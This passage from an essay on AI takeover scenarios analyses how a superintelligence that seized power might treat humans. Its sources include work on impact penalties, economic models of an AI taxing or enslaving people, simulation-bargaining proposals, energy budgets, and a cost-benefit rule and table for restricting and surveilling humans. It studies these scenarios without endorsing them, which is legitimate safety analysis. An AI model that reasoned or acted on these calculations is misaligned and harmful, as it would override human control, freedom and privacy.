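If helping people well is so difficult, an AI could just not help. The participant who doubted Soares's problem suggested this approach to aliens, saying that someone afraid of ruining them can leave them as they are. Nesov proposed something similar as a first approximation to pseudokindness. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give it a fixed allotment of resources and let it run. In his view, talk of satisfying preferences encourages intervention, because something can always be improved.

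This avoids the problem in most of Soares's cases. The baby grows up because nobody stops it, and the gambler either sorts out his problems himself or doesn't. But an AI needs a definition of interference to avoid interfering, and researchers have found one hard to give even for simple agents. According to the summary in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they typically choose a baseline, often a world in which the agent takes no action, and penalise the agent for departing from it.

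One possible baseline for measuring an agent's side effects is the world as it was when the agent started. The world also changes without the agent, so this baseline gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) demonstrates the problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent that only had to reach a certain square also knocked a dish off the conveyor belt, which kept a diner from eating it. *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects this baseline because it would lead to undesirable stagnation. A custodian AI that used it would try to keep humanity as it was on the day of the takeover, and might count every new town as damage.

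The usual alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, but this gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another of the 2018 tests, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it broke, then put it back on the belt. A custodian AI that had stopped an epidemic might likewise cause the deaths it had prevented. Applied in full, this baseline would also require the AI to give back the power it had seized, since humans would still be in charge if the AI had never acted.

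Researchers can remove an AI's incentive to undo good work by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) observes that doing nothing is not always safe. Suppose an AI's machines are already building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. If the AI does nothing, the machines finish the shell and Earth freezes. The AI can only leave people alone in any sense they would recognise by acting to keep a gap in the shell for as long as they need sunlight.

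A superintelligence would understand all this, and these failures come from simple penalties in toy worlds. But they show that "leave them alone" requires choices, just as "give them what they want" does. The AI has to decide where the boundary runs, what to keep out, and whether anything inside could justify crossing it. It would probably make at least one exception for its own sake, to stop people from building a rival AI.

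The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores these choices in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one memoir, the humans may tell the ants things but may not intervene. They identify a fungus that is killing the colonies, cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, and watch the colonies die. In another, the ant hill is sacred. The humans spread across the galaxy and guard Earth against new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes, but may never alter a hill or move one into space. These ants keep the life they know and are better protected than ever before. Conitzer thinks some readers might accept this arrangement, though he adds that the ants might have liked to settle other planets even if it meant slightly different hills.

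An equivalent arrangement for people would pass the test of the five goods about as well as ordinary life does. It would also preserve the evils of ordinary life, including the ones people inflict on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that uploads everyone into a simulated environment and then leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment become dictators and rule until the stars die out. Much of the horror in that case comes from the uploading, because a ruler inside a computer might never grow old and might let nobody escape, whereas dictators on Earth age and their subjects can sometimes flee.

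It is harder to explain why an AI would want both to leave people alone and to protect them. Nesov suggests in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that an AI that aimed to avoid coercion would favour people because they already exist, not because they are the best thing it could create. Habryka expects an AI to lose this kind of attachment to what already exists through reflection. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a superintelligence influenced by Daoism that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals, and lets nature take its sometimes painful course. Jared Harris, a reader, objected that this attitude could lead the AI to preserve natural beauty against the wishes of the humans concerned, or to manage them invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

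Schwitzgebel's main proposal is an AI that is also cautious and seeks the approval of others before it acts. People could ask it to stay out of their lives and still call on it during an epidemic. It would then be granting wishes again and would have to judge which ones to grant. But people would have far fewer ways to ruin themselves by asking for a vaccine than they would with a standing offer of anything they like.

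## The case that self-interest would lead an AI to treat humans tolerably

An AI with no regard for people might still treat them tolerably if it gained by doing so. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) works out when it would gain, borrowing from economists' models of bandits and autocrats. His AI gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson goes through four cases, starting with one in which people can defend themselves.

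### When people can punish the AI or leave it

In the first case, human governments can still punish the AI, for instance by cutting its electricity or computing power. The AI does best if it steals zinc and gets away with it, less well if it buys zinc at the market price, and worst if it steals and gets caught. So it will buy zinc as long as it expects to be punished for stealing, and it should expect that whenever a theft would hurt people more than punishing the AI would. People might let small thefts go. They would live much as they do now, but no takeover has happened in this case.

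In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their zinc production between territories. The local AI can steal everything, after which people leave for good, or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson describes a "market for theft" in which the AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

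Freedom of movement protects people here, so each AI has a strong reason to take it away. Thompson recognises that competition fails to protect people if they cannot flee or if the AIs collude. AIs that can divide the world between them could presumably also agree to return each other's runaways.

### The patient ruler

In the third case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. People's only protection is that they will produce less if the AI takes too much.

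Suppose people make 100 tonnes of zinc a year as long as they can keep 40. If the AI takes everything, it gets 100 tonnes in the first year, but after that people make only 20 tonnes a year, which it also takes. It has no reason to take just 50, because people would work equally hard if it took 60. If it took 70, production would collapse. So it has to choose between 60 tonnes every year and 100 tonnes once, followed by 20 a year.

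The choice depends on the AI's patience. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is how much a tonne next year is worth compared with a tonne now. If δ is 0.9, the yearly tax is worth 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 tonnes today. Taking everything is worth 100 + (0.9 × 20) / (1 − 0.9) = 280 tonnes, so the AI taxes. If δ is 0.3, the tax is worth about 86 tonnes and taking everything about 109, so it steals. In general, if S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it gets each year afterwards and T is the yearly tax, it taxes when

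δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With these numbers, it taxes if δ is at least 0.5. The same condition decides whether an AI with rivals will skim or steal.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns against proposals to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future, since a powerful AI of that kind would be more inclined to take everything at once.

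But patience protects people only while the AI expects to keep wanting what they make. If its own machines will replace human miners after two years, the tax is worth 60 + 54 = 114 tonnes to an AI with a δ of 0.9, while taking everything is worth 100 + 18 = 118, so even this patient AI would take everything.

A ruler might also gain by limiting its own power. Thompson suggests that it could set fixed taxes, cap its share or follow due process before taking anything, because people will make more zinc if they trust that they can keep some of it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another of their online supplements, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it. That seems right if the superintelligence doesn't need people's work. But Thompson's ruler does need it, and would in effect be punished for breaking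 a promise because people would then produce less.

Thompson treats slavery as a variant of this case. A patient owner would give people food, health care and education if that let it extract more from them in the long run, and it would avoid torture if torture made them produce less. Human slave owners often used violence because it made people produce more, so self-interest rules out only cruelty that doesn't benefit the owner.

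### The AI that pays in advance

In the last case, the AI has a single chance to take what people have, perhaps because it has many rivals and a weak hold on its territory. People make only enough zinc for themselves, because a stockpile would invite theft. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore people and put its effort elsewhere, or pay now for zinc they will make later.

The AI pays people for zinc if βE ≥ I, where E is the value of the zinc, I is the value of ignoring people, and β is the discount factor for having to wait. If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI pays when β is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they make only what they need.

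Thompson says people fare worse in each successive case, but his own payoffs don't match this. People whom the AI pays in advance do as well as people whose governments can punish it, and much better than the patient ruler's subjects. They do so well because Thompson assumes that they decide how much to produce and that the AI can't make them work. But an AI with one chance to rob a mine might also seize the miners and make them work.

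### What a ruler would let people have

Thompson says little about daily life, but his logic implies that a ruler would allow each of the five goods only to the extent that it raised output or that preventing it wasn't worth the trouble.

People might have a surprising amount of meaningful activity under a self-interested AI. The AI would need what they made, and their work could go wrong, so the work would have real stakes, which a generous AI would find hard to arrange. But a woman who would rather write songs than refine zinc could write them only if the break made her a better refiner.

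The AI would let people live among friends and family if that made them work better, though it would have reason to break up any group that might organise a strike. It would let them move to wherever their work was most valuable, but not leave its control. If it wanted workers in thirty years, it would want people to have children, and it would decide who had them. Privacy would be the least protected, because people could hide materials such as zinc in a room that nobody watches. The main exception would be for work that surveillance makes worse, which might include invention.

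### Whether people would be worth their keep

All of this assumes that human output is worth having. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes all 60 buns and 15 of the hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. Thompson thinks a superintelligence might likewise leave zinc production to humans and spend its own time on interstellar engineering.

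Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes Sylvania exists. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. According to a reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. To gain from letting sunlight reach Earth, an AI would have to get more from people than it could get by using the sunlight itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if it did.

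Managing people would also take effort. Another reader of that essay imagined a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, which would be a bad deal for the parent however low the wage.

Even in an ordinary market economy, people might not earn enough to live on. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can do every human job. As AI workers multiply, they compete for a limited supply of land and energy. Wages could fall to the cost of running the cheapest worker, and an AI may need less energy than a person to do the same work. Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Under a custodian AI, they would have such income only if the AI chose to provide it.

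Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic and expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI existed. He reasons that human work always saves some computing power, so it is always worth something. But nobody can earn more than the value of the computing power that would replace them. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, and that future computers might reach 10^54.

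Raw operations are a crude measure of useful work, but these figures suggest that timing matters a great deal. Eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers in Restrepo's present-day figure, so an AI that took over soon might find people useful. In the long run, those brains would make up less than one part in 10^26 of the total, so the AI would lose almost no computing capacity if people disappeared.

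Models of less extreme AI suggest that people could lose much of their bargaining power well before then. In a simulated economy in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), everyone still has work after AI arrives, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep an advantage for a while in checking AIs' work and in handling situations where nobody knows the odds, but calls the second advantage "strictly provisional".

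### Whether being useful is safe

People who produced more than they consumed might still be in danger. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that trade benefits both sides only if each can refuse it. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively best at, but he wouldn't have to pay the Portuguese. An AI that found people productive could probably force them to work, so Nesov thinks people are safer if it has no use for them.

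A parable about bees supports the view that self-interest would lead an AI to treat humans tolerably. In 10,000 BC, the bees' leading thinkers write papers warning that humans will one day be powerful enough to wipe out bees. They are right that this could happen, but they overlook pollination, which will give humans a reason to keep bees alive and even protect them.

But humans protect bees mainly in ways that suit humans. Beekeepers take the honey, replace the queens and truck the hives to whichever orchard is in flower. Farm animals, which people also keep for their output, have much worse lives. Bees are also hard to replace, since nobody has found a cheaper way to pollinate most crops on a large scale, whereas a superintelligence would be far more likely to find a way to get zinc with fewer resources.

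Thompson and Nesov could each be right about a different period. An AI that needed people for its first few years would have a reason to keep them healthy and productive. As its machines came closer to replacing them, it would have less to lose by taking everything. Once the machines were running, self-interest would give the AI no reason to exploit people or to look after them.

Thompson suggests that people could then offer a self-sufficient AI something in return for limiting the damage it did to them, and that they would be willing to offer more to prevent worse damage. But this would work only if they had something the AI wanted.

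### Payment from outside

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humans in a luckier world could reward AIs for sparing humans in this one.

In the luckier world, people built an AI that did what they wanted and went on to settle a large part of the universe. Some of them use a little of their wealth to simulate civilisations that are about to lose control of an AI. The simulations are so convincing that a newly powerful AI inside one cannot tell that its world isn't real. If it seizes power but leaves people alive and free, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it 10 real planets. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

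An AI that had taken over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Sparing people would earn it 10 planets if it was in one and lose it one planet if it wasn't. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible should therefore spare people if it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above 1 in 11. The real AI would never receive the 10 planets, but by the time it was sure of that, it would already have made itself unable to harm people.

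The AI may lose far more than one planet. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is nearly 10,000 stars a second, so a reward of 10 planets would not make up for any noticeable delay. But a year's delay would lose the AI only about one part in 5 billion of everything it could reach, or at most one part in 100 million if aliens were expanding toward it. Matolcsi thinks enough people would care about their counterparts to offer more than that.

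A reader doubted that people would keep their promise once they were safe, and compared it to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Another reader pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, rewarding AIs that ignored people, to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi answered that the reward is the part that takes the most resources, and that an AI that wanted every planet for itself would not offer a larger reward than people trying to save Earth would.

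Soares thought that a world incompetent enough to lose control of its AI might have very few close counterparts that succeeded, and that these few would have to bargain for a great many lost worlds. He withdrew some of his technical objections in a long exchange with Matolcsi, but still saw no need for the simulations, because any aliens who met the AI and wanted to save humans could trade for them openly. They could give the AI one star in exchange for the humans and give the humans another to live on. Some aliens might do this in the hope that others would do the same for them. Soares expected many other aliens to act on their own whims, so he predicted that humans' future would be "weird rather than nice".

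*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* widens the range of possible simulators to include anyone who fears total defeat in a conflict. These simulators could test whether the strong spare the weak, which would give the winner of any conflict a reason to leave the loser at least a billionth of its universe. But an AI that has to consider more kinds of simulator can infer less about what they would reward. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail.

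### What a buyer would pay for

Matolcsi would give an AI the full 10 planets if it left people alone, with a deduction for anyone it killed. He would give 2 if only a remnant survived in permanent freedom, and also 2 for uploads whose experiences were like those of living people. He offers another 10 for improvements to Earth, but only ones that he would approve of and that the inhabitants would not really object to.

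An AI that earned the basic 10 planets would probably leave people with most of the five goods. Matolcsi wants the next generation to grow up, have children and keep trying to improve the world, and the AI to intervene only to prevent disasters such as the creation of a rival AI. He doesn't ask the AI to make people as happy as possible, because he thinks that goal may be too vague and could lead it to do things people would reject. The AI would only need to predict what the buyer would reward, which he compares to what models already do in training.

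But the gap between his prices for living people and for uploads might be too small. Oliver Habryka argued in the discussion that an AI in a hurry might quickly scan everyone's brain and revive humanity a few years later. If the delay from keeping people's bodies alive would lose the AI more than the value of eight planets, it would do better to upload everyone and accept the lower price. A buyer who wanted living people would have to pay enough extra to cover the AI's loss from the delay.

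Yudkowsky and Soares describe a buyer with no such preference in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*. An AI kills everyone but keeps records of them. Its probes eventually meet aliens protected by their own superintelligence, who buy a copy of the records and run digital humans in an "alien zoo" for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such a takeover, but they don't consider it a happy one.

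Records are also more practical to sell than living people. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so an AI would have to keep people alive for tens of millions of years before it could show them to a customer. Records need no food or sunlight, and the AI could sell copies to everyone it met. A buyer who wanted to study humans might be just as happy with a record. Only a buyer who minded that people had died would have a reason to pay more for living people, and even that buyer might prefer to run its own simulations of the dead. Soares thinks humanity's distant friends might run such simulations instead of paying the AI.

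The humans in the alien zoo would not have chosen to be there, and their living conditions would depend on what the aliens wanted to observe. Aliens curious about human society might simulate a whole town and let its people marry, quarrel and move away, while aliens curious about solitude might simulate one person alone, thousands of times.

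## How much a good life costs beyond bare survival

An AI that kept humans alive, whether out of concern, for profit or for payment, would have other uses for the resources it gave them. If a good life took far more resources than survival, an AI with only a weak reason to keep people alive might provide only enough for survival.

### Energy for eight billion people

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that an AI that wanted to keep everyone's bodies alive could do it with a fraction of that sunlight.

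Decent living conditions take more energy than bare survival. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated the least energy that could provide these conditions for everyone in 2050. They listed what a person needs, including 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of water a day, a phone, schools, hospitals and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Then they added up the energy needed to make and run all of it with the best available technology. The total was 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, or 485 watts, not counting the energy in the food itself. Travel accounts for about 3 gigajoules of this, roughly as much as a person's body uses in a year.

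That estimate assumes shared homes, little meat and very efficient machines. With looser assumptions about consumption and technology, it rises to about 40 gigajoules. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) uses a later estimate for current technology, which averages 22 gigajoules. It finds that with today's inequality within countries, average use would have to reach 43 gigajoules before the poorest tenth had enough. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 such studies and finds that estimates differ most for transport.

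People in rich countries use several times as much. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the energy supply in 2025 at 119 gigajoules per person in Germany and 270 in the United States. These figures include losses in power stations, which the decent-living estimates leave out, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

| Eight billion people living on | Gigajoules per person a year | Watts per person | Total in terawatts | Parts per million of the sunlight Earth receives | Parts per quadrillion of the Sun's output |
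|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism alone | 3.2 | 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Decent living, best technology | 15.3 | 485 | 3.9 | 22 | 10 |
| Decent living, current technology | 22 | 700 | 5.6 | 32 | 15 |
| German energy supply | 119 | 3,800 | 30 | 170 | 80 |
| American energy supply | 270 | 8,600 | 68 | 390 | 180 |

The American energy supply per person is about 85 times what the body needs, but providing that much for everyone would still take less than one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. It may also be more than people need. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in social outcomes level off somewhere above 100 to 150 gigajoules per person a year.

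Growing food takes far more energy from sunlight than the food contains, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them. In *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues estimate that decent living for everyone would take about 22 million square kilometres with the diets and technology of 2015. That is about 15% of Earth's land, and it receives roughly 4% of Earth's sunlight. Most of this land is for food, with meat alone accounting for 4 million square kilometres. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity could supply everyone with as much energy as the average American uses, on less than a tenth of that total area.

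An AI could avoid using farmland by making food in factories. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as calories, each person's food would take a kilowatt, or 8 terawatts for everyone. Feeding people kept permanently inside a sealed shelter would therefore take very little energy by an AI's standards.

### From a shelter to a living planet

Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. This is about 2,500 times as much energy as eight billion people would use at the American rate. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would not have to give up any more energy for people to be comfortable, since their fields and solar panels would use light that was already arriving. It could save a lot of energy by keeping people in a shelter instead of on a living planet, but almost none by holding them at subsistence on that planet.

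The 4.5 parts in 10 billion is a minimum, because it assumes that the AI catches all the light that misses Earth. If the AI put its collectors near Mercury's orbit and left open a permanent belt wide enough for people on Earth to see the whole Sun all year, about 0.7% of the Sun's light would escape through the belt. The AI could get close to the minimum by building its collectors beyond Earth's orbit, or by using mirrors to send Earth its light.

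For an AI that planned to expand beyond the Sun, slower industrial growth would matter more than lost sunlight. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month, but he still thinks it is probably the AI's largest loss from keeping physical humans alive.

Waste heat is one reason an AI might have to slow down. The world's total energy supply is now about 19 terawatts. If industry on Earth grew from that level and doubled every month, its waste heat would equal 1% of Earth's sunlight within seven months, about as much extra heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap. Less than four months later, it would be ten times as great. An AI that wanted people to go on living outdoors would have to stop expanding on Earth before then, even if its factories in space were not ready. If eight billion people each had the average American's energy supply, they would add only about 4% as much heat as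 industry would at the 1% level.

As a share of everything an AI could reach, a month's delay would be a far larger loss than sparing Earth's sunlight, though both would be tiny. If the AI could reach 4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, Earth's sunlight would be about one part in 10^30 of the starlight available to it. By Ord's estimate of three galaxies lost per year of delay, waiting a month would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 16 billion of those 4 billion galaxies.

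Greenblatt thinks keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth of the AI's long-run resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving Earth. Keeping them physically alive in a shelter would take an amount in between. An AI with a very weak wish to spare people could therefore have a reason to scan them instead of preserving Earth, but it would have much less reason to preserve Earth and keep the people on it poor.

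A reader of Yudkowsky's essay distinguished between an AI that cares a little and one that cares enough. If AIs are taking Earth apart, air and food are no longer freely available and have to be manufactured. An AI willing to spend a dollar on a person's survival might not spend enough to build a space habitat. This is a strong objection to expecting survival, but it gives less reason to expect survivors to be miserable, because an AI that had built the habitat would need only a little more energy to make it comfortable.

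Keeping people comfortable would at first be a larger burden than keeping them alive. Supplying everyone with as much energy as the average American would take more than three times the world's present supply, so an AI in a hurry might give people only what they needed to survive until its industry had grown. If industry doubled every month, total energy supply would pass that level in less than two months, and after a few years people's comfort would take only a tiny share of it.

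### Goods that need more than energy

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues stress that material goods are necessary for wellbeing but not sufficient. Their account of human needs also includes taking part in society, autonomy, and time and space for imagination and play, none of which has its own energy figure. The woman of fifty in her clean, warm rooms might use far more than 15 gigajoules a year and still have none of the five goods.

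People have had most of the five goods on very little energy. Late-Palaeolithic foragers each used about 5 gigajoules a year, including food and cooking wood. They lived among relatives, raised children and did work they relied on for food. But they needed a great deal of land, and Millward-Hopkins and colleagues note that foraging could feed less than 1% of the people now alive.

Community mainly requires enough people within reach of each other, and an intact Earth already has them. In a shelter, the AI would have to house more people to provide it, but a thousand people living as Americans do would use only 8.6 megawatts, about the average output of one of the largest offshore wind turbines.

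Housing people alone takes more resources than housing them together, so saving resources would not be a reason for an AI to keep people apart. The 2020 estimate allows 10 square metres per person plus 20 square metres of shared space per household, which comes to 15 square metres each in a household of four. A person living alone to the same standard would need 30 square metres, as well as her own cooker and fridge.

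Leaving people some problems to solve gives them meaningful activity, and it may take an AI less energy than solving everything for them. Suppose a village has to cross a river by a ford, and the AI could build a bridge in an afternoon. If it waits, the villagers may spend two years learning to build one, argue about where to put it, and end up with a bridge their grandchildren will use. But somebody may drown at the ford in the meantime. An AI that cares only about keeping people alive would count the possible drowning as a loss and place no value on the two years of work.

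The AI could choose which problems to leave to humans. It might cure cancer and still let people run their own schools, where they can undo the harm from a bad decision. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested something similar for property. The reader thought that humans trading with far cleverer AIs would soon lose whatever they owned, and that the AIs might let this happen but pay everyone a basic income so that no failure was permanent. Someone could then open a restaurant, lose her savings and still eat. She would have a real stake in the restaurant, and feeding her if it closed would take very little of the AI's resources.

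Energy becomes easier for an AI to give away as its supply grows, because a gigawatt is then a smaller share of the total. Restraint doesn't become easier with growth. A rich parent who lets a child cycle to school alone takes the same risk as a poor one, and an AI with a whole galaxy would still have to accept that someone might drown if it let the villagers build their own bridge. How much the AI gives up by holding back depends on what else it wants, which might include safety, tidiness, information or control.

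Restraint also has to last. An AI could set aside a million years of fuel in a single decision, but it would have to leave people's letters unopened every day, and it couldn't restore their privacy after reading them. Likewise, people have freedom of movement only if the AI keeps letting them leave, even when it would prefer them to stay. This restraint could put the AI at risk if people used their freedom to work against it.

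### Yudkowsky's billionaire

An AI would need a reason to give humans resources, even if they needed very little. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. Sparing Earth its sunlight would take the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, but nobody can count on Arnault to give them $77. He could easily spend that much on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky argues that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

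Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. It would have been correct to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate, though Arnault chooses which causes get the money. Another reader imagined humanity asking a far more advanced successor to GPT for an Earth. The AI replies that every earlier generation of AI could ask for one too, and that simulated humans would suit its research better than a planet of real ones. Others answered that humans have a special place as the species that made AI possible.

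Another reply is that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. Most people see a difference between refusing to give a stranger $77 and taking $77 from her, and taking it seems much worse if she will die without it. An AI that had learned this distinction might apply it to Earth. But an AI that cared only about its total energy would count the gap in its shell as the same loss under either description.

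Yudkowsky also expects an AI to want more energy however much it has. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. One of his readers countered with the Go program AlphaGo, which often gives away points late in a game it is certain to win, because its training rewarded winning, not the margin of victory. Similarly, an AI whose aims could be fully satisfied might leave Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a hundred different wants would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always help satisfy.

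His argument refutes the claim that an AI would leave humans alone, even if it did not care about them, because the solar system is so big. But he says that the solar system's size would hardly matter if the AI did care. An AI that keeps humans alive has some reason to do so, though that reason may not extend to their comfort. If Earth's sunlight is worth $77, enough energy for everyone to use as much as Americans do is worth about 3 cents, and enough for human metabolism alone is worth about a thirtieth of a cent. Someone who had paid $77 so that a stranger could live would probably add 3 cents to make her comfortable, unless he cared only that she stayed alive. In that case, like Arnault with the $77, he would have no reason to give up even a small sum.

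### Impatience and continuing attention

The estimates of what a delay would lose assume a patient AI. An AI that values next year's results less than this year's could see postponing everything by a month as a serious loss, even though it would still reach nearly all the same galaxies. Thompson's ruler, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, was patient enough to tax people instead of robbing them. But delaying everything it wanted by a month would reduce the total value by nearly 1%, about 140 million times the share a perfectly patient AI would lose. So an AI could be patient enough to rule people for profit but too impatient to slow its industry for their benefit.

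Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from power it would only get later, and it may prefer a deal with humans that benefits it sooner. If it did take over, people would be more likely to lose their homes and outdoor lives than their comfort. It might move them into shelters to avoid a month's delay in building its industry, and once that industry had grown, it could supply the shelters well without slowing down.

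Looking after people would also take the AI's attention for as long as they live. If the AI gave every person a separate guardian program that ran on a kilowatt, the programs would together use 8 terawatts, less than half of the world's present energy supply. Organisation is the greater difficulty. As Greenblatt observed, people and institutions rarely get around to small wishes that have nothing to do with their main work. An AI could avoid this by building a separate system whose only job was to look after humans. It would then have to keep that system working well, for example by noticing if rules written generations earlier no longer suited people.

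A shelter takes less energy than a living planet but probably more attention. Its air, water and food depend on machines, and a fault the AI overlooked for a day might kill everyone inside. On a living planet, plants renew the air, rain refills the rivers, and people repair their homes and care for their sick. The AI would still have to keep sunlight reaching the planet and stop its own industry from interfering. But an AI with plenty of energy and little interest in the details of human life might find it easier to leave people a planet than to run a shelter for them.

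## Whether free humans would be a danger to the AI that keeps them

A custodian AI with plenty of energy might still deny people their freedom because free people could threaten it. They might attack its machines, help an enemy it already had, or build a rival AI. A rival would be the gravest danger because, although saboteurs could wreck a power station, probably only another superintelligence could overthrow the custodian, and humans would already have shown that they could build one.

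In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that this gives an AI a reason to kill people even if they are no match for it. To live with them safely, it would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a competitor while clever people tried to evade its monitoring. He thinks killing them sounds much easier, and if people fought back, as Levin expects, the AI would have even more reason to kill them.

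Soares describes an AI that does not care about people at all. An AI with some reason to keep people alive would accept a little trouble to do so, and the difficulty of watching them would mainly affect the conditions it kept them in. People are easier to watch if they are few, live close together and own nothing complicated.

Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that a slight wish to spare people would matter much less to an AI than its own security. An AI that was strong but not yet dominant might kill most people to slightly improve its chance of staying in charge. It might instead spare them, because that could help it keep human allies for a while.

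### A rule for restricting people

An AI that weighed its security against people's freedom might follow a simple rule. It would impose a restriction when

pL > C + V

Here p is how much the restriction reduces the chance of serious harm to the AI, L is what the AI would lose if the harm happened, C is the amount of resources enforcement would use, and V is how much the AI values the freedom it takes away.

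Some invented numbers show how demanding this rule is. Suppose enforcement uses a trillionth of everything the AI could ever have, and the AI values people's freedom at a billionth of it. The AI will then restrict people whenever doing so removes a risk of losing everything that is greater than 1.001 in a billion. On Ord's estimate of the galaxies lost to delay, putting off its expansion by a month would use only about a sixteenth of the billionth it would give up for people. But the same concern for people would not make it accept a risk of just over one in a billion that somebody builds a successful rival.

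Nobody could measure a risk that small, and even a superintelligence might have to guess whether it was one in a billion or one in a trillion. People's freedom would therefore depend largely on how the AI treated dangers it could not rule out. They might live much as they liked if it ignored the remotest dangers, but they could do very little if it guarded against all of them.

The rule also implies that the AI would tolerate smaller dangers. Suppose the worst that rioters could do was burn down a factory worth a millionth of a billionth of the AI's resources. Even if the AI knew the fire was coming, it would not restrict everyone to save the factory, because it valued their freedom a million times more. It might therefore let people riot but forbid them to own computers.

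### Why privacy might go first

An AI that watches people closely can more safely allow them other freedoms. In the invented example below, the AI values people's freedom to travel and meet at half a billionth of its resources, and their privacy at another half a billionth. All the figures are in billionths of the AI's resources.

| Arrangement | Value of the freedoms people keep | Expected loss from human threats | Cost of enforcement | Net value to the AI |
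|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to travel, unwatched | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Confined, unwatched | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | −0.501 |
| Free to travel, watched | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.489 |
| Confined and watched | 0 | 0.005 | 0.002 | −0.007 |

The AI does best by letting people go where they like while watching them, because also locking them up would add little to the AI's safety.

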